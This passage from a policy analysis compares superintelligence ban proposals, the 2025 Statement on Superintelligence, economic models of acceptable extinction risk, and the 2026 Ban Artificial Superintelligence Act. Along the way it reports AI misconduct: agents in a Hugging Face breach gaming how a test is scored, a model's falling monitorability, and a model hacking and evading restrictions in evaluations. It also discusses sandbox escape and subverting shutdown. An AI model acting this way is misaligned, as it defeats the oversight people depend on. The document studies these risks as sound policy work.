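| Why safeguards stop being enough | The forbidden abilities let a system defeat them | People cannot follow or direct a system that much faster and more complex |
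| Route to lifting the ban | A science that predicts a system's abilities; no stated route for superintelligence | An international decision to raise the cap |

ControlAI's reason is fairly easy to test. Evaluators can check whether a model can escape a sandbox or speed up AI research, even if a clever model makes the test less reliable. Aguirre's claim that no safeguards would let people control a superintelligence is harder to check. He asks the reader to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster. He thinks people trying to control a superintelligence would be like a fern trying to run General Motors.

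Aguirre bases part of this on Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory. Roughly, it requires a controller to have as many adjustable settings as the system it controls has ways to vary. This simple reading rules out too much. A thermostat with one setting can keep a room warm, despite the countless moving molecules in the air, because it has to control only the average temperature. People would likewise need to control only a few things about a superintelligence, chiefly whether it harmed them. Aguirre's stronger point is that a superintelligence might look for ways around its controls, which air does not do. He admits that the formal results fall short of mathematical proof, and he holds out some hope for a very different design with provable safety.

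He also uses the fern to answer people who want each generation of AI to align the next. A first-grader charmed by the fern looks after it and writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover seems to work, but the company will serve the fern only as far as its executives happen to care about ferns. The analogy fits later generations of AI better than early ones, because people, unlike a fern, can inspect and correct the early ones.

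Aguirre has another reason for a ban that no improvement in alignment would remove. An obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, and a rival state might go to war to prevent that. Even without a war, leaders who relied on its faster and better advice would gradually do little more than approve it. This goes beyond the four claims behind the case for a halt, which all concern whether safeguards are good enough, available or used. It also makes a safety proof a poor condition for raising the cap, because the proof would not address the distribution of power. Aguirre partly deals with this by adding that people should decide only after a worldwide discussion.

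### Computing as a measure of danger

Aguirre concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He chose it because inspectors can count it. A regulator and a company may argue about whether a model is autonomous, but the number of operations is much harder to dispute.

Better algorithms are the main problem for a fixed compute cap, as they are for the draft treaty. Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold improvement each year, based on image recognition, which is slower than the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Even at that rate, a requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall by a factor of about 90 million over ControlAI's 20 years, to around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about three hours. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even a few years of it would make the cap useless.

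The agency could lower the cap to compensate, but it would have to measure algorithmic progress that companies keep secret, and each cut would restrict more harmless systems. A LessWrong commenter considers this the main weakness of *A Narrow Path*, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop better algorithms. Miotti agrees that computing thresholds are not enough, citing models like o1, which become more capable by doing more computing when they answer. He wants the capability bans to work alongside the thresholds. The bans make ControlAI's plan more robust to better algorithms, provided that someone can detect the banned abilities.

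Aguirre's count of computing is broader than the usual one because it includes everything that could have affected an output. A small model's total therefore includes the computing used for any larger model it learned from. The count would also combine the computing of agents that build on each other's messages, as those behind the Hugging Face breach did. But it stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material. A company might keep its total down by having staff edit one model's writing before feeding it to the next, so regulators would have to decide how much editing counts as significant.

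### Useful systems on the wrong side

Critics of ControlAI's plan have objected most to the rule against AIs improving AIs. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* wrote that the rule added little protection beyond the other conditions and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand, so ordinary software that improves other software would stay legal. The critic answered that the rule is still onerous because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI today are found systems.

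The critic is right about the definition, though Miotti's examples on the Future of Life Institute Podcast narrow the rule somewhat. He would forbid using GPT-4 to considerably help develop GPT-5, but would allow AI that designs chips or transcribes a meeting about AI research. Courts would settle the cases in between. In October 2024 the rule seemed to restrict what companies might do next. Claude now writes almost all of Anthropic's research code, so enforcing the rule today would force at least one leading developer to change its daily work.

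The ban would also cover automated alignment research, in which found systems improve other found systems, because the rule makes no exception for safety improvements. Supporters could add one, but an agent skilled at training models for safety could use much the same skills to make them more capable. Losing this research is probably the ban's biggest drawback for anyone who thinks it is the best hope of controlling a superintelligence, though it would matter little to someone who agrees with Aguirre that people could not control one.

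Hacking raises the same difficulty. ControlAI lists it as a precursor to superintelligence, but the same skill makes Astra useful to defenders. Aguirre's tiers would allow such a system, up to the computing cap, with strong enough assurances.

Aguirre argues that the world can get most of what it wants from what he calls Tool AI, which avoids combining all three properties. AlphaFold, for example, used about 100,000 times less computing than GPT-4. Several limited systems could also work together on a broad problem, with people supervising each part. He concedes that cures for some diseases would come later, and that pushing one property very hard tends to strengthen the others, so an extremely capable general system may be hard to keep passive. The line between tools and agents would therefore need constant policing.

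### Rivals that do not comply

Both plans need the United States and China to agree, but neither can force a great power to do so. Aguirre admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". He appeals to self-interest instead, arguing that a superintelligence nobody could control would take power from the Chinese Communist Party as surely as from the American government, so a race would only decide which country lost control first. This argument works on leaders who believe nobody could control a superintelligence, but those who expect to keep control have a reason to sign an agreement and cheat.

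To deal with cheating, Aguirre proposes controls built into the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, so a few firms could install the controls in nearly all of them. The controls could block a chip from connecting to others outside an approved list, or shut it down unless a regulator renewed its permission. They could also verify its location by timing its replies. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a coded message within that time must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

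This would make secret training much harder for anyone who has to buy chips, but it would do less to stop a state that learns to make its own. The controls would also have to cover more and smaller machines every year. Aguirre's figures suggest that the cost of a given performance falls by about 30% a year, so after ten years a cluster would cost about 3% of its original price.

The plans differ on where to begin. Aguirre thinks prohibitions have to be largely international, because a developer can avoid a national ban by moving. ControlAI asks countries to legislate at home first and build pressure for a treaty. By its account, more than 20 British parliamentarians backed its campaign in under three months. It has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States, where lawmakers introduced bills to ban superintelligence in 2026. An early national law would hardly stop a determined developer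 abroad, but it would bind companies based in the country, which in the United States include most of the leading developers.

Some people accept that a ban could work but fear the powers it would need. Miotti answers that governments already stop people from building nuclear weapons at home without becoming totalitarian. He adds that dangerous AI in every household would eventually require far more surveillance than controlling a few data centres does now.

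### Miotti and his critic in Persuasion

In 2026 Miotti argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The magazine later published a reply by a critic who has worked with computers for decades. The critic accepts regulation and wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, but he thinks the case for a prohibition rests on mistakes about the technology.

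One supposed mistake is to treat intelligence as a quantity. The critic compares it to beauty or virtue, a judgement covering many separate competences, so he thinks it makes no sense to say that machines will pass a human level. Miotti agrees that nobody can measure intelligence today but thinks science can change that. If the critic is right, ControlAI has a serious problem, because its regulator could never apply the rule against AI that surpasses people in general tasks, and the measurements planned for Phase 2 could never be developed. The other prohibitions could still be enforced, since an inspector can establish that a system broke out of its environment without a scale of intelligence. This is a good argument for writing the law around precursors.

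The critic also doubts that AI can improve itself without limit. He writes that programs have long translated and optimised other programs, and that nearly all real processes settle into a steady state. If each round of self-improvement brings half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each brings 90%, the total approaches ten times the first gain. Both processes level off, but the second might do so far above human ability. Aguirre sees no barrier at the human level, and the critic gives no reason to expect one. The critic's argument counts against endless self-improvement, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on that.

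He finds it preposterous that AI would develop its own goals and decide to exterminate people, and adds that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. The second claim is less convincing now that Astra's monitorability has fallen. The first is harder to judge. No AI has shown a settled wish to harm humanity, but the Hugging Face breach suggests that a system can be dangerous while pursuing a mundane aim its developers never meant to give it, such as learning how a test is scored.

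The critic's best argument is that a ban could block the benefits of advanced AI. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus, and advanced AI might help with asteroids, climate change or failing power grids. He thinks AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, and asks whether fear of destruction should rule out the chance of rescue. Under both plans, developers could still build specialised vaccine designers, with safeguards against their use for weapons. The universal vaccine would be lost if designing it needed a general system above the line. Even then, the chance of rescue would have to outweigh the danger of the system itself, and the critic estimates neither.

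## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the cost of waiting

ControlAI and Aguirre wrote plans for lawmakers. On 22 October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement that anyone could sign. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it: strong public buy-in, and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

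The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* contains no computing limit, enforcement plan or end date. The institute explains in the preamble that it wants to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that a broad coalition repeated both of the Statement's conditions in March 2026.

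### The signatories and the poll

The institute sought support from across American politics. Its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, as now dated on the institute's website), lists as signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates and several evangelical leaders. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry brought the text wide press coverage.

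The statement had more than 1,000 signatures at launch, according to Fortune (2025). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, counted over 50,000 that autumn, and by late July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, drew more than 30,000 signatures for its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Elon Musk signed that letter and then founded his own AI company, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, so a signature is weak evidence of what a person will do.

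Alongside the Statement, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all.

That 64% combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the breakdown: 30% wanted superhuman AI never to exist, and 34% would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. So about a third of Americans chose something like the Statement's own position, and nearly as many wanted a permanent ban. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher, which Transformer discloses.)

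The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll by claiming that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% supported the status quo, but the other 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would accept superintelligence under strict rules. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) fuller analysis also shows some resignation, since most respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway.

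### What it would take to lift the ban

Because the prohibition is conditional, people can sign the Statement while believing that safe superintelligence is possible. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wrote that scientists must work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Fry, by contrast, thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people "could neither understand nor control", which would mean that no safeguard could be adequate. Both views are compatible with the Statement, which opposes lifting the prohibition before its conditions are met but does not require lifting it afterwards.

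The scientific condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so a proof that it *could* be would not be enough. They would need to be confident in the method and in the people using it, including whether a company under competitive pressure would skip steps and whether a hostile state could steal the weights. Alignment specialists could not settle these questions alone.

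Nobody has the job of judging whether a consensus exists. Governments could ask an international panel, perhaps like the one that writes the *International AI Safety Report*, but they would have to decide whose opinion counts. Researchers at the leading companies know the systems best but often own shares in their employers, so excluding them would make the panel more independent but less informed.

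Scientists could also agree on how large the risk is but disagree about whether it is small enough to accept. If every expert put the risk of extinction at 2%, some would call that safe compared with the alternatives and others would call it unacceptable. The Statement's condition needs a maximum acceptable risk, or at least something to compare the risk with, and the Statement gives neither.

Scientists could in principle agree that a machine is safe before anyone builds it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, physicists agreed that its collisions would not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays had been hitting the atmosphere with more energy for billions of years. There is no comparable natural evidence for superintelligence. Researchers would have to rely on a theory of how training shapes a system's aims, which they don't have, or on evidence from weaker systems,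 whose good behaviour may not carry over.

The requirement for broad scientific consensus gives sceptics something close to a veto. If researchers stayed as divided as LeCun, who sees little danger, and Hinton, who sees a great deal, the ban would continue even if most of them thought the work safe. Supporters can reply that this is the right default when a mistake would be irreversible, and that developers should have to persuade the doubters. But a few people will probably doubt any argument that a superintelligence is safe, so whether the ban could ever be lifted depends on how much agreement counts as "broad".

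It is unclear which public would have to buy in. The institute polled Americans, but a superintelligence would affect everyone. The Statement does not mention a vote, a treaty or a parliament. If the 30% of Americans who chose "never" did not change their minds, American support could not exceed 70%, which might or might not count as strong. Campaigners can also change public opinion. In early 2026 the institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign on AI in five American states, and companies with far more money could campaign for the other side.

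Still, this condition covers Aguirre's worry about the power an obedient superintelligence would give its owner, which a safety proof can't address. People could accept that a system was safe but refuse to let a particular company or government have it.

### Vague terms and strong enforcers

One criticism is that nobody can ban something they can't define. The preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming everyone at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's announcement uses "most" instead, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses "vastly more capable than humans". The announcement's definition would forbid a system that beat every person at 70% of tasks, but the preamble's would allow it.

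The definition of superintelligence can decide the argument. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a 2026 article by Miotti, describes superintelligence as swarms of AI systems "which no human can control". If that is what the word means, a controllable superintelligence is a contradiction and the scientific condition can never be met. Russell's description of the Statement suggests a better answer. If the signatories are only demanding adequate safety measures for dangerous technology, they don't need to agree on exactly when it becomes superintelligence. That is enough for a petition, but an inspector would still need to know which training runs to stop.

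TAG24 reports that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have accused the institute of slowing innovation and giving ground to China. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to start the debate, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that pushes the world in a totalitarian direction. If the pause exempted national security, development might move into military programmes with less democratic oversight. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability.

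Signatories reply that power is already concentrating. Tegmark points to a few powerful companies that openly aim to build systems able to replace every human job. Miotti answers the point about China by proposing that any American ban come with international agreements, and that AI development for defence and commerce continue. His proposal works best while a dangerous training run needs a large data centre. As computing gets cheaper each year, inspections would have to cover smaller data centres too. A ban that waits for a consensus could last many years.

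Bostrom thinks a leading developer could avoid many of these dangers by using its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He concedes that current leads amount to a few months. A government could instead permit superintelligence once it met a safety standard, but he expects lawmakers to find it hard to define sensible criteria precisely enough, a difficulty the Statement's signatories also face.

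He also describes how a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Someone who means to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep putting it off. Similarly, leaders who are neither old nor ill would have little reason to approve superintelligence in any particular year, and their successors might reason the same way.

### How much risk growth would justify

The remaining criticism is that a ban forgoes the growth and the cures that superintelligence might bring. Several signatories answer that people don't need superintelligence for either. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants AI tools that cure diseases and calls smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary". Superintelligence may be unnecessary for curing many diseases, but nobody can show that it is unnecessary for curing all of them. The criticism is therefore worth testing on the assumption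 that superintelligence would bring benefits that narrower tools could not.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked how much danger the gains would justify in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose published form is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. In his simplest model, people use a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while they do, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year of use also carries a risk δ that AI kills everyone, so the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to make

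e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible, where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption c, and death counts as zero.

A little more use costs a share δ of this total, because that is the chance of losing all of it. It also raises consumption by a share g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being, where u′(c) is the gain from one more unit of consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the gain, as a share of u(c), is at least δ. Rearranged, that means

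u(c) / (c × u′(c)) ≤ g / δ

Jones compares the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, with the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. For an average American, he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a figure he says he made up. Growth divided by risk is then 10, so people should keep using the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

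How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit. The value of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or c ≈ 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), about 33%.

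With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Well-being is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| Risk aversion | Consumption when use should stop | Years of use | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
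| γ = 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, and the best choice in every row is never to use the AI. The dividing line is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can estimate the extinction risk from AI that precisely. Even someone with logarithmic preferences, who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction when the yearly risk is 1%, should refuse any use of the AI when it is 2%.

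Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing in the extreme case because it justifies almost any gamble for unlimited wealth. With γ = 2, he calculates that people should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most about 7% for an AI that delivered infinite consumption at once. The limit is this low because the most they could gain is one-seventh of the well-being in that best future, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. With γ = 3, the limit is 2.6%.

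### What longer lives do to the answer

Extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life lose value much more slowly. Jones therefore adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

He also discounts the future by 1% a year. When this is added to the 1% chance of dying, a person's future years are together worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life now. With the lower death rate, they are worth 1/0.015, or about 67. An extinction risk of 25% would cancel this gain, since 75% of 67 is 50. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk a little further. The table gives the largest one-time risk worth taking for an AI that brings 10% growth.

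| Risk aversion | Lifespans unchanged | Lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For people with ordinary risk aversion, then, almost all of the case for a large gamble comes from medicine. The effect is more extreme when a lower discount rate gives the future more weight. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings unlimited wealth then falls to about 3% if lifespans stay the same, because more is at stake, and rises to 91% if they double. This range is too wide to guide government policy, but it suggests that the two sides should be debating whether a superintelligence would extend life much further than safer tools could.

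Jones's calculation is more relevant to a permanent ban than to the Statement, because he compares using the AI with never using it. He acknowledges that it may be better to delay until safety research has lowered the risk, and that his formulas would apply once the risk could not be lowered further.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares delays of different lengths. He objects to likening the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day without it. He likens the decision instead to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who must choose whether and when to have a risky operation.

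He considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life at any extinction risk below 97%, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 would exceed 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

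Waiting is better than launching at once if the risk is falling. In Bostrom's basic model, each year of delay lowers the extinction risk P at a rate r, through safety research, but people also die during that year at a rate m₀. Their deaths matter to the comparison only if the launch would have succeeded. Those who survive the delay have lived another year, which is a very small part, m₁ = 1/1,400, of a 1,400-year life. The gain from waiting equals the cost when

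r × P = m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

so the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The next table applies his formula to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

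When safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little, so an immediate launch is the best option at a 50% risk of catastrophe. When research is fast, it is soon finished and the best delay is short. The best delay is longest when research moves at an intermediate pace. Discounting the future lengthens the best delay somewhat, and a better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it.

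No scientific consensus would call a 19% chance of extinction safe. On these numbers, people who followed the Statement would still be waiting long after launching became the better option in Bostrom's model. The difference arises because the model counts the deaths that happen during the wait, not because of any disagreement over the risk.

The cost of waiting is smaller than in the model, at least at first. A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Deaths are concentrated among the old, so an average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year. With a death rate of 0.8% and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6%. It would rise again during a long delay, as the people now alive grew older.

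Bostrom also points out that better medicine would reduce the number of people who die while waiting. If narrower tools cut the death rate to a tenth of his 2.5%, the launch point under the same formula would fall below 2%, and the best delay from a 50% starting risk would be about 32 years. This supports Moore and the other signatories who want AI tools for medicine, because such tools could save lives during the ban and weaken the case for ending it early. Bostrom doubts that they would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach most patients. But the same delays would apply to a superintelligence's cures, and in his model death rates fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched.

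He advises moving quickly to a system that could be launched, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system under controlled conditions. A ban on development would forbid this, and safety research might then progress too slowly to satisfy the scientists. But people could only study a finished superintelligence if they could contain it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first attempt has to succeed, studying it would be the dangerous step.

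### The unknown rate of safety progress

Both the ban and the short delay depend on r, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens when a regulator has to set rules without knowing r. The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. It also promises that development will run no more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

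In Gan's illustration, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. By the end, the model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing devoted to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole reduction around 17 months, which is within the 30 months allowed. If safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

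In one of Gan's cases, a company that did its safety research first and then repeated the original development path would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while its customers would lose a modest 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the exact percentages matter less than the trade-off between delay and risk. A deadline limits the delay but leaves the risk dependent on how well the research goes, whereas the Statement's signatories would accept whatever delay is needed to bring the risk down to a loosely defined level. They can do without a deadline only if the ban also holds back rivals.

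### Whose lives the models count

The surgery comparison fails on consent, because a patient chooses the operation but whoever launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people. Bostrom recognises that they would not all choose the same launch date. With his formula and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, someone with ten years left to live would prefer to launch once the risk fell to about 48%, but someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to about 13%. He argues that giving extra weight to the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, but an average over many people can justify a risk that most of them would refuse.

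Jones's model has a similar result for income. With γ = 2 and a 2% yearly risk, the average American should refuse to use the AI, but someone with half the average American's consumption should accept. A year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to that person, and the cutoff for accepting is 5. The institute's poll of Americans may therefore be a poor guide to opinion in poorer countries, where people have more to gain. The models may also be a poor guide to what people there want, since they might value their children's survival in ways that neither model includes.

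Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied to Bostrom as one of the existing people whose interests the paper is about. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He reads the paper as mostly favouring speed. That reading goes a little further than Bostrom, who writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy.

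Counting future generations would change the answer most. Bostrom deliberately leaves them for later work, though he argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and future people count. In a rough calculation where superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 80 billion future people count equally, less than 0.1 points is enough.

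Jones gives future people some weight through his discount rate, but he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people feel otherwise, and that this could justify more caution. Neither model includes the ways a superintelligence could go badly without killing anyone, such as a permanent dictatorship or people losing any say in their own future.

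The requirement for public buy-in is at least an attempt to ask the people who would bear the risk. Aguirre complained at the launch that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK". But only living people can vote, and if the Statement's signatories are right about the danger, most of the people with something to lose have not yet been born.

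## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. A ban needs a more precise definition of superintelligence than a petition does, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a defendant had built one.

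### A ban, a precursor rule and a pause

The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently, ban weaker systems that have certain precursor capabilities, and pause other advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

| Systems | Rule | What could make them legal |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Nobody may develop or deploy one; a new department supervises the destruction of any that exists | No safeguard or finding that the sponsors name |
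| Systems with a precursor capability | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy one, even inside a company | Removing the capability |
| Other advanced AI | Development stops until the department has rules and a review process | The department's approval |

According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the pause would last until a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set its rules. A slow start would therefore lengthen the pause, which gives developers a reason to want the department working quickly. Once the department was running, companies would need its authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a company to disconnect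 a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Casar says the bill would also halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons, and the press release mentions systems that subvert shutdown commands. The reasoning resembles ControlAI's argument that governments should act while people can still stop these systems.

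A person who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. It would have to dissolve, lose its charter and stop doing business permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A large developer could treat California's maximum fine of $1 million for violating a safety framework as a business expense, but it could not treat dissolution that way. However, a government might hesitate to dissolve a company that much of the economy relied on.

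The sponsors call the ban on superintelligence permanent, so lifting it would presumably take a new act of Congress. A developer with excellent security, alignment and oversight would still break the law, because the bills define superintelligence only by what a system can do. The ban is a terminal halt in the strict sense, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would let governments lift its prohibition once scientists agreed and the public approved.

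Some of the bill's supporters sound closer to the Statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who expects the current path to end in catastrophe and thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and people shouldn't gamble on it. Neither claims that no safeguard could ever be adequate, though that claim would most easily justify a ban with no way to lift it.

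### How the definition changed in September

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the legislation and introducing it. Under either version, a system counts if it meets a test of general performance or a test of catastrophic ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gave the broader version.

| | Summary of 3 September | Press release of 23 September |
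|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds people | Exceeds people |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Easily modified systems | Included | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic ability | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

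Dropping "match" raises the threshold considerably. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what many researchers mean by AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence.

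Omitting easily modified systems could weaken the bill's protection. If a law covers only a system's behavior as released, a developer could comply by training a model not to use its dangerous capabilities, and a thief could easily reverse that training. The September summary closed this loophole, and a law about capabilities should probably do the same.

In remarks quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar also described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Under that definition, a system that people could reliably switch off would not be superintelligence, however clever it was. Developers could then argue that their safeguards made a model legal, and the ban would work much like the top level of a safety framework. The bill's own definition does not allow that argument.

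The word "superintelligence" has become less clear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Officials would then use nearly the same term for all AI and for the kind the bill would ban.

### GPT-6 Astra under the American definition

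Applying the bill's definition to GPT-6 Astra shows which parts of it an inspector could use. The evidence comes from tests that OpenAI and outside evaluators ran before and shortly after the model's release.

| Part of the bill | Evidence on Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds people across most domains | Fixed or diagnosed 78% of 41 research faults; solved none of Irregular's seven hardest security challenges | Depends on which people and which domains |
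| Can destroy or disempower humanity | Below OpenAI's marks for Critical biological ability; no successful attack on a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests | Probably not |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Below OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement | Arguable |
| Gets round restrictions to hack into computers | Built a working attack on a web browser without ideas from staff; attacked outside systems in AISI's simulations | Almost certainly |

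The performance test is hard to apply because it leaves unclear whether a system has to beat an ordinary adult, a specialist or the best person in the world. Suppose a court listed 20 cognitive domains and found that a model beat the typical adult in 14 of them and the leading specialist in three. The model would be a superintelligence by the first comparison but far from one by the second. Astra might well qualify by the first but not the second. The court would also have to choose the domains, and a list with more mathematics and programming would make the same model look more superhuman.

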